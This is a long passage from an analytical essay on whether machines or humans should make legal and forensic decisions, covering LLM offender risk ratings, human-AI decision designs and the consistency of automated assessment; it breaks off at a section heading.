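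The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5, a 2025 model, with 61 federal judges. Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, describes the case, in which a passenger was injured in a traffic accident while getting a lift from a friend. The judges and the model had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each party was, and whether the law was a rule or a looser standard.

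GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges made errors even when they had a clear rule. According to a passage from the paper posted by a Hacker News commenter, the judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. "Correct" means the answer the researchers thought the law required, so GPT-5's perfect score measures legal compliance, not whether the result was just.

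People disagree about whether the judges' response to sympathy was wisdom or error. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the two may be the same thing. Posner and Saran observe that the model behaved like students whom few people would consider qualified to judge. In his lecture Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison is suggestive but weak. Experience may teach judges when to bend the law, but secure jobs and years of deference could also make them careless about following it.

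Whether a judge's response to sympathy is an error depends on what the law requires the judge to decide. In the war crimes appeal, a more sympathetic portrayal of the defendant had no bearing on whether the lower court had followed precedent, so responding to it looks like an error. If two defendants have the same legal case and one wins because he comes across better, the other can fairly complain of unequal treatment.

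At sentencing or parole, the law often makes such facts relevant. Tasioulas notes that sentencing guidelines can treat repentance as a ground for leniency. Where they do, a judge who ignored it would be making an error. Neither experiment tested sentencing or release decisions. A model that follows the law closely might also follow an instruction to consider repentance, but that would need to be tested separately. The same question arises in real courts when judges depart from a risk score to spare young defendants.

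### Explaining the decision and answering for it

Tasioulas begins his account of the rule of law with the point that people can plan their lives around the law only if officials apply the rules they have announced. He connects this with "rational autonomy", the capacity to step back from desires and habits, weigh reasons and act on the result. He mainly asks whether a decider without that capacity can fully respect it in someone else. In the abstract of a 2023 version of the essay, he lists explainability, answerability and reciprocity as values that people neglect when they focus on output.

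Of the advantages claimed for human judgment, explainability is the one better machines could most easily supply. Anyone can recalculate a PSA score and see which facts produced it. LLMs' explanations are harder to trust because, as Posner said in his lecture, LLMs generate plausible reasons that may not be what produced the decision. He sees a similar gap in human judging, between the "official story" in a written opinion and how the judge reached the result.

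Huq adds that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that algorithms contain reasons, since designers choose the data and factors for a purpose before anyone uses the tool. Those reasons are general, however. The designers of a points table can explain why missed hearings count against defendants, but they know nothing about a particular defendant and can't explain why those points should send him to jail.

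Someone who answers for a decision must be able to face questions, blame and perhaps dismissal, and greater accuracy doesn't make a machine answerable in that sense. Chakravarti describes a jury's verdict as a willingness to bear accountability for punishing someone, though the history she recounts complicates this. According to the legal scholar James Whitman, medieval Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish, and the requirement of unanimity eased the moral burden by spreading it across twelve people.

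A signature is also weak evidence that anyone exercised judgment. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have an AI tool recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. At least one human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if they agreed. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The state could hold the referee responsible for a bad ruling, but someone working that fast would have trouble giving independent reasons for it.

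An agency head who adopts a formula, publishes it and defends its results in public may be more answerable than that referee. To meet the demand for accountability, therefore, an identifiable person must have real control over the outcome but need not decide each case from scratch.

### Judgment by another person as respect

A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, presents the shared humanity of judge and litigant as a mark of democracy. On this view, someone who might one day stand trial has a reason to take the consequences of judgment seriously, and a jury trial has value even when another process would have produced the same verdict. Improving the machine would not remove this objection to machine judgment, because the machine still could not be sent to prison.

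The argument applies better to juries than to most risk assessment. Jurors come from the general public and could plausibly find themselves on trial. A forensic psychiatrist is much less likely to become a patient in the hospital where she assesses people, and a parole board member is unlikely to become a prisoner, though both still share a common humanity with the people they judge.

Huq doubts that people find human judgment more dignified in practice. In a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may classify people within minutes, discuss their failings in public and perhaps dislike them for bad reasons. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. He also suspects that the wish for human contact reflects present habits, and that a later generation may find machine decisions ordinary.

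These are good objections to the claim that people always feel more respected by a human. They don't fully answer the democratic argument, which concerns the relationship between citizens and the people who judge them, regardless of how anyone feels. Humiliating hearings are also a reason to improve hearings. But a defender of human judgment has to compare machines with the hearings people actually receive, and a rushed bail hearing may offer little of the respect that makes the argument attractive.

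### Duties of care and honesty

Tasioulas opens his essay with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves and prescribes by trial and error, without listening to patients or explaining anything. The other treats free citizens, learns from the patient and the patient's friends, explains the illness, and gets consent before prescribing. Plato's speakers agree that the second kind is much better.

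Applied to risk assessment, the passage suggests that a clinician owes the person in front of her more than a correct answer. She should also listen, explain, and say only what she believes, however accurate machines become. If she signs a report that presents a machine's conclusion as her own professional opinion, she misleads the court even if the conclusion is right.

It still permits a good deal of delegation. Doctors rely on laboratory tests without repeating the chemistry, and Grove and Meehl's argument about penicillin implies that care requires the most reliable method available. A clinician can honestly report a score, explain what it means and say where she disagrees with it, but she cannot conceal how she reached her opinion. Plato's bad doctor is also human, so the passage supports listening and explanation more clearly than it supports excluding machines.

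The analogy is also imperfect because Plato's free patient can refuse treatment, while a prisoner usually cannot refuse the consequences of an assessment. A forensic clinician may work for the court or the prison, and her honest report may keep the prisoner locked up. She owes him honesty about that role, but she cannot offer him the partnership Plato describes.

Tasioulas also worries that if machines make most legal decisions, people may lose the practice they need to decide well and to notice when a machine is wrong. A clinician who no longer assesses anyone would find it harder to meet even the limited duty of checking a score before she reports it. Regular practice on real cases could reduce the problem without requiring a human to decide every case.

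### Is there a right to a human decision?

Human judgment can have value without everyone having a right to it. Huq argues that such a right would have an effect only if it required a person to decide or review after the machine has classified someone, because people already choose the data, factors and goals for any current tool. European data protection law and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* both point toward such a requirement.

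The case for a right to a human decision is most persuasive when a machine makes an obvious mistake. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it.

Huq replies that some applicants whom the machine had correctly refused (he calls them the Elizabeth Taylors) would also appeal, and that a reviewer cannot easily tell them apart from people like her. Money, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Suppose 100 refused applicants appeal, 20 of whom were wrongly refused. If a reviewer reverses 15 of those refusals but also reverses 20 of the 80 correct ones, the number of errors rises from 20 to 25. In bail cases, the extra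 errors could include releasing someone who then commits a serious violent crime.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. The review spared 15 people a wrongful refusal but led to 20 wrongful payments to people who did not qualify. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful payment would keep the review. Huq is right that the review has drawbacks, but counting all errors equally does not show that the drawbacks outweigh the advantage.

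Huq rejects the main arguments for a human decision and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, with audits of the whole system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up his idea that people should demand better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the general argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must improve on them. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

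Others share the aim but propose different means. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, and calls for other legal ways to support human agency. *Aristotle and AI* (2024) defends a qualified right, under which machines could not make some decisions and people could opt out of others or appeal them. Tasioulas himself does not call for a general ban. He thinks the values of explanation, answerability and reciprocity do not by themselves show that AI could never properly replace a judge.

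Huq's case is strongest against claims that depend on machines being worse than humans, such as the claim that machines cannot use individual facts. It is weaker against the view that a state must hear people before it uses force against them. He does not find that view compelling, but he acknowledges in a footnote that he cannot completely answer it because he offers no full theory of the state's legitimacy.

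His alternative would also leave the prisoner without a hearing. Even with a well-calibrated score, the prisoner would have no opportunity to say that the record is wrong, that he has changed, or that the state should show mercy. He needs to say this to someone who will listen and can change the result.

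## The case for combining the two

A fixed rule gives two prisoners with the same record the same forecast, and a parole board can listen to a prisoner and change its mind. One proposal is to have software supply a consistent starting estimate and a professional make the final judgment. Shai Farber, a legal academic in Israel, argues for doing this with LLMs in his November 2025 pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*.

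One proposal combines an LLM and a clinician in two stages. The LLM first reads the case and writes a report that flags the main historical factors and gives a baseline score. A clinician then uses the report as an aid, adds recent changes and circumstances that the model may have missed, and writes the final assessment. Clinicians would all start from the same baseline, and a person could still explain the result to the prisoner and answer for it.

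The baseline makes clinicians more consistent only to the extent that they defer to it. Suppose two clinicians would rate a man 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the model rates him 4. If each clinician moves halfway towards the model, their ratings become 3 and 4. The gap between them halves, and their average rises from 3 to 3.5. Ignoring the model would leave the gap unchanged, while adopting its rating would close the gap but leave no role for their judgment. Moving halfway cuts the clinicians' noise term in the error equation to a quarter and leaves a bias midway between theirs and the model's. The proposal therefore cannot provide full consistency and full human judgment at once. Its value depends on how accurate the baseline is and on whether clinicians depart from it in the right cases.

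### Where the idea comes from

Farber credits the idea to research led by "Elyosef" (a misspelling of the psychologist Zohar Elyoseph's name), which he says emphasises balancing AI's consistency and analytical power with human judgment to maintain ethical integrity. *An Ethical Perspective on the Democratization of Mental Health With Generative AI* (Elyoseph, Gur and colleagues, 2024), the work he cites, supports this attribution only loosely.

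The essay by Elyoseph and colleagues is about access to mental health care. It does not discuss offenders or weigh the consistency of AI against human judgment. In the most relevant passage, they warn that therapists may trust AI too much and miss things in what a patient tells them. They advise therapists to balance their use of AI with empathy, intuition and clinical judgment.

Elsewhere they value AI for producing varied explanations, which is close to the opposite of consistency. They had Claude and ChatGPT explain one patient's depression through cognitive theory, a theory about early childhood, a blend of several theories, and finally a newly invented "Wilted Plant Theory". They also hope that AI will fit treatment to the individual, a task Farber gives to the clinician. A model that can explain the same patient in several ways may help a therapist brainstorm, but that is no reason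 to trust it as a baseline. The case for the two-stage proposal therefore has to come from Farber's own data.

### What the pilot found

Farber used ten invented case reports, which he modelled on patterns in real cases and structured around the HCR-20V3. Three criminologists, each with at least eight years' experience and current certification in the HCR-20V3, rated all ten cases on a scale from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high). Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, in the versions available in September 2024, rated the same cases on the same scale, for a total of 60 ratings.

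The models' average rating was 3.4 and the criminologists' was 2.8. The models also agreed with one another more closely (ICC = 0.79) than the criminologists did (ICC = 0.56).

The models' written reasons mentioned prior violence, substance abuse and mental disorder about twice as often as the criminologists' did. In one case, a criminologist acknowledged a history of violence but cited six months of better impulse control, while Claude wrote that the "recurring history of violence indicates a high risk of violent behavior recurrence". The models more often recommended intensive treatment and psychiatric monitoring, while the criminologists more often recommended a gradual return to the community and help with work.

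Farber suggests that a model trained on text may give history too much weight because past violence appears in files as discrete facts, whereas motivation to change is harder to capture in text. That is plausible, but he counted how often each factor came up, not how much it affected the rating. If the models wrote longer reports, they would have mentioned every factor more often.

According to a December 2025 correction, the models in the pilot also never had the HCR-20V3 manual or any of its text. They worked from the case reports and general instructions to act as a clinical criminologist, while the human assessors had trained on the tool. The differences in ratings could therefore come from the method as well as the assessor. The pilot used a five-point scale instead of the HCR-20V3's own rating of low, moderate or high.

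### How much the pilot can support

Farber's cases described invented people, so he had no outcomes against which to check anyone's accuracy. He acknowledges that reliability does not guarantee validity, but concludes that the models showed "a tendency to overestimate risk". He found only that they rated risk higher than the criminologists did. It is equally possible that the criminologists underestimated it, and Farber mentions that optimism or a focus on recent events may have misled them.

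The ICC of 0.79 also measures agreement between three different models, whereas a hospital would probably use one. The hospital would need to know whether that model gives the same rating when a clinician submits the same file a week later or words the request differently, but Farber reports no repeat runs. Choosing a model could even matter more than choosing a criminologist, since the models' averages in his study ranged from 3.2 to 3.6 and the criminologists' only from 2.7 to 2.9. With ten cases, though, either range could be partly due to chance.

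Ten cases are also too few to establish that the models agreed more closely than the criminologists. Farber gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.41 to 0.69 for the criminologists' ICC and 0.68 to 0.86 for the models', which barely overlap. A standard formula gives much wider ones. It first converts the ICC into F, a ratio that compares the variation between cases with the variation between raters of the same case. For three raters:

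F = (1 + 2 × ICC) / (1 − ICC)

For the criminologists, F is 2.12 / 0.44, or about 4.8. With ten cases and three raters, the 95% interval runs from F divided by 2.84 to F multiplied by 3.67, or about 1.7 to 17.7. These limits correspond to an ICC between about 0.2 and 0.85. The same steps give about 0.5 to 0.94 for the models. These ICC intervals are approximate because the formula is for a slightly simpler version of the ICC than the one Farber used, but they clearly overlap a great deal.

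The published distribution of ratings also has errors. Farber states that 15.0% of the criminologists' 30 ratings were 1s, but 15% of 30 is 4.5. Of the ten percentages he gives for the two groups, only one corresponds to a whole number of ratings out of 30. The models' percentages imply an average of 3.28, not 3.4. The two groups' percentages each imply a standard deviation of about 1.1, but Farber reports 0.7 for the models and 0.9 for the criminologists. These may be clerical mistakes, but they make it impossible to reconstruct the ratings from the published figures.

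The pilot gives researchers a reason to run a larger study with real cases, known outcomes and repeated runs of each model. It does not establish that an LLM's baseline would improve a clinician's final judgment, because Farber's criminologists never saw the models' ratings.

### Structured professional judgment as an older compromise

People wanted to combine consistency with judgment long before LLMs existed. *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm* recounts Doyle and Dolan's three generations of risk assessment: unstructured judgment, actuarial tools, and structured professional judgment, which was meant to combine the strengths of the first two.

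Structured professional judgment (SPJ) gets its consistency from a fixed list of factors, each with a written definition, not from a baseline score. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains that SPJ's designers take the factors from the wider research literature and do not tune them to one sample, which should help the list work in new places. Clinicians can also add a factor of their own if it seems highly relevant to the person. But *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that critics object to the informal way clinicians then combine the factors.

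The critics have a point, because the skilled readers in Meehl's casework study failed at combining the facts. Supporters of SPJ can reply that an assessment should produce a plan as well as a forecast. A formula can add up points for "insight" and "living situation", but a clinician cannot tell from the total what kind of housing would keep a patient safe. This is a good reason to use judgment in the formulation and the plan, but a weaker reason to use it for the final rating of low, moderate or high. That rating is the kind of forecast Meehl had in mind, with a short list of possible outcomes.

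Minoudis (2025), in *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3*, describes structured guides as decision support aids that may shorten detention and improve public safety if they make professional judgment more reliable and valid. Otherwise, the existing human and economic harm from violence will continue or even get worse.

Supporters of actuarial tools compromised by allowing some clinical judgment. *Betting Against the Odds* describes how, in 1990, Andrews and colleagues added a clinical override to the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, an actuarial instrument for offenders. The assessor calculates the score and can then change the result. Farber presents his proposal within the framework of the HCR-20V3, but it resembles this override more than it resembles SPJ, because the clinician adjusts an existing score.

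LLMs also change the division of labour within SPJ, since rating the factors no longer requires a person. *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* describes a prototype in which LLMs rate the items of TRAP-18, an SPJ guide to assessing the risk of terrorist violence. The system also justifies each rating, estimates a probability and drafts the formulation. Its developers intend it to support forensic practice and report high consistency with human raters on the warning behaviours closest to an attack. But a clinician who received a complete draft might do little more than sign it, like the referee in Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits.

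### Other ways to share a decision

Farber's two stages are one arrangement among many. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) group nearly all of these arrangements into three types. In assistance, a person decides with a machine's help. In combination, a formula merges the person's and the machine's forecasts. In delegation, each case goes to either the person or the machine. Within each type, the details of the arrangement determine which skills the person needs.

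| Design | How it works | What people must do well |
|---|---|---|
| Score first | The assessor sees the score before forming an opinion | Notice what the score leaves out |
| Judgment first | The assessor records an opinion, sees the score and can revise | Form an independent view, and give it up when it is wrong |
| Free override | The assessor can depart from the score for any reason | Recognise exceptions that nobody foresaw |
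| Limited override | The assessor can depart from the score only for listed reasons | Identify the exceptions on the list |
| Merged forecast | A formula combines the assessor's opinion with the score | Gather and interpret facts the machine lacks |
| Second reader | The assessor decides, and the machine flags some decisions for review | Decide most cases correctly, and reconsider when challenged |
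| Clear cases only | The machine settles some cases and passes on the rest | Decide the difficult or serious cases |

Farber wants clinicians to see the score before forming their own judgment, and he says the models' consistency could help anchor human judgment against drift. Researchers who study these workflows more often treat anchoring, the pull of a number seen early, as a danger. Whether it helps or harms depends on whether the score is better than the clinician's own judgment.

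*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's answers before or after recording their own. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who saw the AI's answers at the start agreed with it more, including when it was wrong. Those who recorded their own answers first rarely revised them, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall. A parole service would therefore have to decide whether it is more worried about staff accepting an algorithm's mistakes or failing to correct their own.

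Recording an opinion first also leaves evidence of how it changed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and made a final prediction. A parole service that worked this way would have the assessor's first opinion, the score and the final rating for every case. An auditor could later check whether the changes had made the ratings more accurate, at least for prisoners who were released. If assessors always see the score first, an auditor can't tell what they would have thought without it.

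Assessors can also work without a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) discusses software that gives advice only when asked, and evaluative AI, in which software sets out evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. A clinician might ask what in the file supports or undermines the view that a patient's violence depends on his drug use. The clinician still does the reasoning, but there is no common baseline, so this approach would do less to make different clinicians agree.

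A free override lets the assessor act on any fact the tool misses, such as a broken leg, but also on a mood. US federal probation has a limited override. According to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, officers can override the risk class given by the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, an actuarial tool, for certain policy reasons, including that the person is a sex offender, is persistently violent or has mental health issues.

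A closed list of reasons for overriding the formula can keep out idiosyncratic ones, but it deals poorly with cases like Meehl's broken leg, which matter because nobody thought of them in advance. If an agency can foresee an exception well enough to list it, it can often put the exception into the formula instead. A list makes more sense for reasons that are not about probability. For example, an agency might supervise a persistently violent person closely because a new offence would do so much harm, even if the chance of one is modest. An agency would still need an open-ended override for unforeseen facts, with the reason recorded at the time.

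**Merging the forecasts.** A formula can also treat the clinician's opinion as one more piece of evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that does this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives a man a 30% risk of violence. From past cases, the agency knows that his clinician says "high risk" about 60% of people who become violent and 20% of people who do not. If she says "high risk" about him, his combined risk is:

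(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

If she says "low risk", it falls to about 18%. Her opinion matters, but the formula determines how much. This is close to the division of labour that Meehl favoured.

The calculation is correct only if, among people with the same outcome, the clinician's opinion is independent of the model's forecast. Two assessments that draw on the same file are unlikely to meet that condition, and even less likely if she sees the score first. Nalisnick and colleagues also show that such methods lose some of what the person knows. The formula receives only "high" or "low", so a tentative opinion counts as much as a confident one. However accurate it is, this arrangement leaves a prisoner with nobody who can change the result after hearing him, because the clinician controls only one input.

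In one arrangement, the clinician decides alone and software checks the decision afterwards. *Predict Responsibly*, a machine-learning paper on dividing decisions between models and people, mentions auditing a human decision-maker as one use for a model. If a hospital assesses 200 patients and the software's assessment differs from the clinician's for 30 of them, a colleague can review those 30. This takes much less work than assessing every patient twice, and each patient still gets a decision from someone who has met them.

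The review cannot catch errors that the clinician and the software share. Its effect also depends on which disagreements lead to a review. If the software tends to give higher ratings, as the models did in Farber's pilot, most flagged cases will be ones that the clinician rated lower than the software did. A hospital that reviews only those cases can raise ratings but not lower them, so it will gradually become more cautious without deciding to.

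One way to combine algorithms with human judgment is to let a model decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) calls its general method for doing this "learning to defer". A simpler system passes a case to a person whenever the model is unsure, while learning to defer also takes into account how well the person is likely to do. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about each of two defendants, and judges are right about 80% of cases like the first but only 60% of cases like the second. The system should pass the first case to a judge and keep the second, although the model is equally unsure about both.

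To do this, the system has to identify the cases that people judge better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and unattainable when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. Such information is also what makes human judgment worth having. Consider two prisoners with identical recorded facts, one of whom has a sister who is ready to house him. A parole board would learn this at a hearing, but the system that decides who gets a hearing cannot distinguish between the two prisoners, so it must give a hearing to both or neither.

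Kentucky avoided this problem by dividing cases according to what was at stake, without trying to predict when a judge would do better. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studies a programme that the state phased in between 2013 and 2017. People with low risk scores who were arrested for certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours were released automatically without bail. Everyone else went to a judge as before. The programme deliberately limited judges' discretion because judges often depart from recommendations. This removed little deliberation, since judges had been making these decisions within a few minutes, usually after a phone call from a pretrial officer.

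Albright estimates that the eligible group spent about 42% fewer hours in detention, and that missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Because the programme also removed bail requirements, these results do not isolate the effect of replacing the judge. A similar scheme continues as the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, which covers low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026).

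In Kentucky, the automatic part of the system can release people but cannot detain them. Defendants who qualify leave jail without a hearing, and the rest can still ask a judge to release them. Louisiana's parole law, by contrast, automates the refusal of a hearing. Kentucky's arrangement is much easier to reconcile with the principle that a person should decide before the state takes someone's liberty. It still has a downside for the victims of any additional offences, and for courts when defendants fail to appear.

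## Whether automated assessment is more consistent

Kentucky's automatic release and Farber's two-stage proposal both count on software to treat like cases alike. An assessment method can be consistent in four ways:

- It is repeatable if the same facts produce the same result every time.
- Its assessors agree if different people who use it on the same person reach the same result.
- It agrees with other tools if they put the person at about the same level of risk.
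- It is stable if the result survives a software update or a differently worded request.

No method guarantees agreement with other tools, because each tool's designers make their own choices. The methods differ more on the other three.

| Method | Repeatable? | Do assessors agree? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured judgment | No, since mood and fatigue matter | Often poorly | Habits can drift |
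| SPJ guide | Partly, since the assessor still weighs the factors | Fairly well in research, sometimes much less in practice | Until a new edition appears |
| Points table filled in by hand | Yes, once someone has settled the answers | As well as they agree on the answers | Until someone revises it |
| Fixed formula fed from databases | Yes | No assessor is needed | Until someone revises or retrains it |
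| LLM | Not fully | Only if they submit the same file and request | Only if the agency freezes the model and the wording |

Software's clearest advantage is repeatability. The PSA will give the 45-year-old shoplifter a 3 for new arrest every time a clerk enters the same record. Repeatability is harder to measure in people, because a psychologist who scores a file twice may remember the first score. Most of the figures for people therefore measure agreement between assessors, while several of those for LLMs measure how closely a model's repeated assessments match.

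### How far human assessors agree

Agreement between experts can be much lower in court than in research conditions. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2008) examined trials in which one US state sought to detain sexual offenders after their sentences. In 23 of them, experts for opposing sides had scored the same man on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which asks clinicians to rate traits such as lack of remorse. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between their scores was 0.39, and the differences usually favoured the side that had hired the expert.

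Lawyers may pick experts who already tend to score high or low, so the trials could not show that being hired changes a score. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues tested whether it does. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

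The gaps were smaller on the Static-99R, a points table for men who have committed sexual offences. Its questions about age and past convictions leave less room for interpretation. So a fixed formula can reduce the effect of an evaluator's partisanship on the score.

Estimates of rater agreement for a single instrument can also vary widely. For TRAP-18, the SPJ guide for assessing the risk of terrorist violence, a 2015 study led by its developer, J. Reid Meloy, reported an average kappa of 0.895, while a 2023 study by Vargen and Challacombe reported ICCs between 0.20 and 0.63. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both results appear in Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*. The ICC of 0.56 for Farber's three criminologists falls within the 2023 range.

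### Scoring by hand and by computer

People filling in a points table can disagree about the answers, and an agency can reduce this disagreement by taking the answers straight from its databases. In *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Duwe and Rocque (2017) studied prisoners released in Minnesota in 2014. They compared automated risk scores with those that the state's prison staff had produced by hand using a tool called MnSTARR.

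The staff's scores agreed closely, with ICCs from 0.81 to 0.94. The automated scores still predicted reoffending significantly better, and predictions got worse as disagreement between raters grew. This is good evidence that even modest inconsistency makes predictions less accurate, at least for a tool built from recorded facts. Duwe worked for the department that had developed MnSTARR, so a comparison by outsiders would be useful.

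This kind of automation works well for facts already in a database, such as age and convictions. LLMs might extend it to factors such as insight, but their results are less repeatable than a points table's.

### Giving a language model the same file twice

Acklin and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o rate one man on TRAP-18, an assessment guide with eight warning behaviours, such as making a direct threat, and ten background characteristics, such as a personal grievance. The model's description of TRAP-18 included inaccurate items, so the researchers gave it a 2,430-word teaching guide before giving it an anonymised 2,850-word file from a real case. The model rated the file in under two minutes, while two trained people took 3 and 2.5 hours.

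The two human raters agreed on all eight warning behaviours, and the model's ratings matched theirs. The human raters disagreed on two of the ten characteristics, for a kappa of 0.58. One disagreement was over whether the man had failed to form a lasting sexual bond. One rater marked this failure absent because he had married four times, while the other marked it present.

The researchers then ran the model five times with the same file, guide and instructions. It gave the same rating every time for 12 of the 18 items, but its ratings for the other six varied. One of those six was whether the man had a history of criminal violence, which the model marked present in one run and absent in four.

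For the warning behaviours, any two runs gave an item the same rating 85% of the time on average. The model marked 40% of these items present and 60% absent, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the model covered:

(0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

The figure for the ten characteristics was 0.67. Acklin and colleagues call both figures substantial agreement, the usual label for values in that range. But on the warning behaviours, the model's five runs agreed with each other less than the two people did. Only two of the five runs would have matched the people on all eight behaviours, so the perfect match in the first comparison was partly luck.

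One file cannot support a general conclusion either way. The man was also a poor fit for TRAP-18, since he had a severe paranoid psychosis and no political motive. Meloy, who co-wrote the paper, earns income from the instrument.

Part of the variation may come from how the researchers used the model. An LLM's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words, and zero makes its output most predictable. Acklin and colleagues asked for zero in their typed instructions, but researchers normally set the temperature through a programming interface, and they acknowledge that the model may not have applied it. Repeat tests are still needed even when the temperature is properly set to zero, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). Small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change an answer, and so can an unannounced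 update by the company.

Wording is another source of variation. ChatGPT-4o had trouble with an item called "failure to affiliate" with an extremist group, so the researchers changed the phrase to "rejection by". The model's rating of that item then matched both human raters' ratings. Its ratings of two items that had not been reworded also changed, and agreement with the first human rater fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Because the model's ratings also vary when the wording stays the same, a single run of each version cannot establish which changes the rewording caused.

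Running the model several times and taking the most common answer would help. Across the five runs, the most common answer matches the two people's on every warning behaviour. This would not help with two of the background characteristics, which the model marked present in all five runs and both people marked absent.

A hospital or police force considering the later TRAP-18 prototype, described in *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment*, would also need to know how often the prototype's ratings of the same case change.

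Two more papers give further reason for caution about the consistency of LLMs. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) found that adding irrelevant details made LLM risk scores for psychiatric hospitalisation less stable, with the first five details having the largest effect. Real prison and hospital files are full of irrelevant details, so tests with short, clean summaries would understate this problem. Asking for a logical analysis changed the stability of the scores for two of the models, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA, while asking for clinical judgment gave the most stable scores. In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), where LLMs predicted reoffending, the models often returned malformed answers or failed to finish.

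LLMs can be much more consistent on other tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 models judge the same material five times at a temperature of zero, with three different prompts. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%, and it varied very little between prompts. Even at that rate, two runs scoring the HCR-20V3's 20 factors would differ on at least one factor for about 60% of patients, assuming agreement on each factor is independent of the others. Most of those differences would be small, but a few could move a patient from moderate to high risk.

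These tests don't establish how consistent the best current models are. The named models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 or earlier, and no test of repeated runs on offender risk files appears to have used a 2026 model. Newer models may well read a file more reliably. But unannounced updates would remain a problem even with a more capable model, unless the agency can keep using a fixed version.

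### Why two sound tools can disagree

A perfectly repeatable tool can still give different results from an equally good one. In *Forks Over Knives*, Greene and Shmueli (2020) call this "predictive inconsistency". Developers make many choices when they build, test and introduce a tool, and equally justifiable choices can give the same person different scores.

Suppose analysts are building a tool for a parole board. They can define reoffending as a new arrest or a new conviction, follow people for one year or three, and drop cases with missing records or estimate the missing data. These choices allow eight defensible models. A man with many arrests but few convictions might have a 45% risk under one model and 25% under another. If the board refuses parole above 40%, the analysts' choice of model, made years earlier, determines whether he is released, and his file would not show this.

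Some of these choices are difficult even for careful analysts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) uses the example of a child welfare hotline, where the task is to predict which children will be reported again within six months. Families under formal investigation also received counselling and home visits, so a low rate of new reports among them could mean that the children were at low risk or that the help worked. The researchers asked LLMs to build the model and varied only a hint in the request, to test whether the wording affects how an LLM handles the problem.

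Greene and Shmueli do not expect anyone to eliminate predictive inconsistency in a society whose members reasonably disagree. They propose that developers document the reasonable choices and calculate each person's score under all of them, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. The parole board would then see "25% to 45%" instead of "45%". The wider the range, the more the prisoner's score depends on the analysts' choices, and the less the board should rely on it. The method doesn't remove the disagreement, because somebody still has to decide which choices are reasonable enough to include.

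The same risk label can also mean different things on different tools. Dutch probation officers use the Static-99R for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences and a tool called OxRec for everyone. "High" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on the Static-99R, but on OxRec it starts at 30% for violent reoffending and 50% for any reoffending. The tools predict different outcomes, which could justify different thresholds. But the Dutch software shows officers only the category for the Static-99R, so an officer could easily assume that a man rated "high" on one tool is about as likely to reoffend as a man rated "high" on the other.

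### One error in every case: OxRec in the Netherlands

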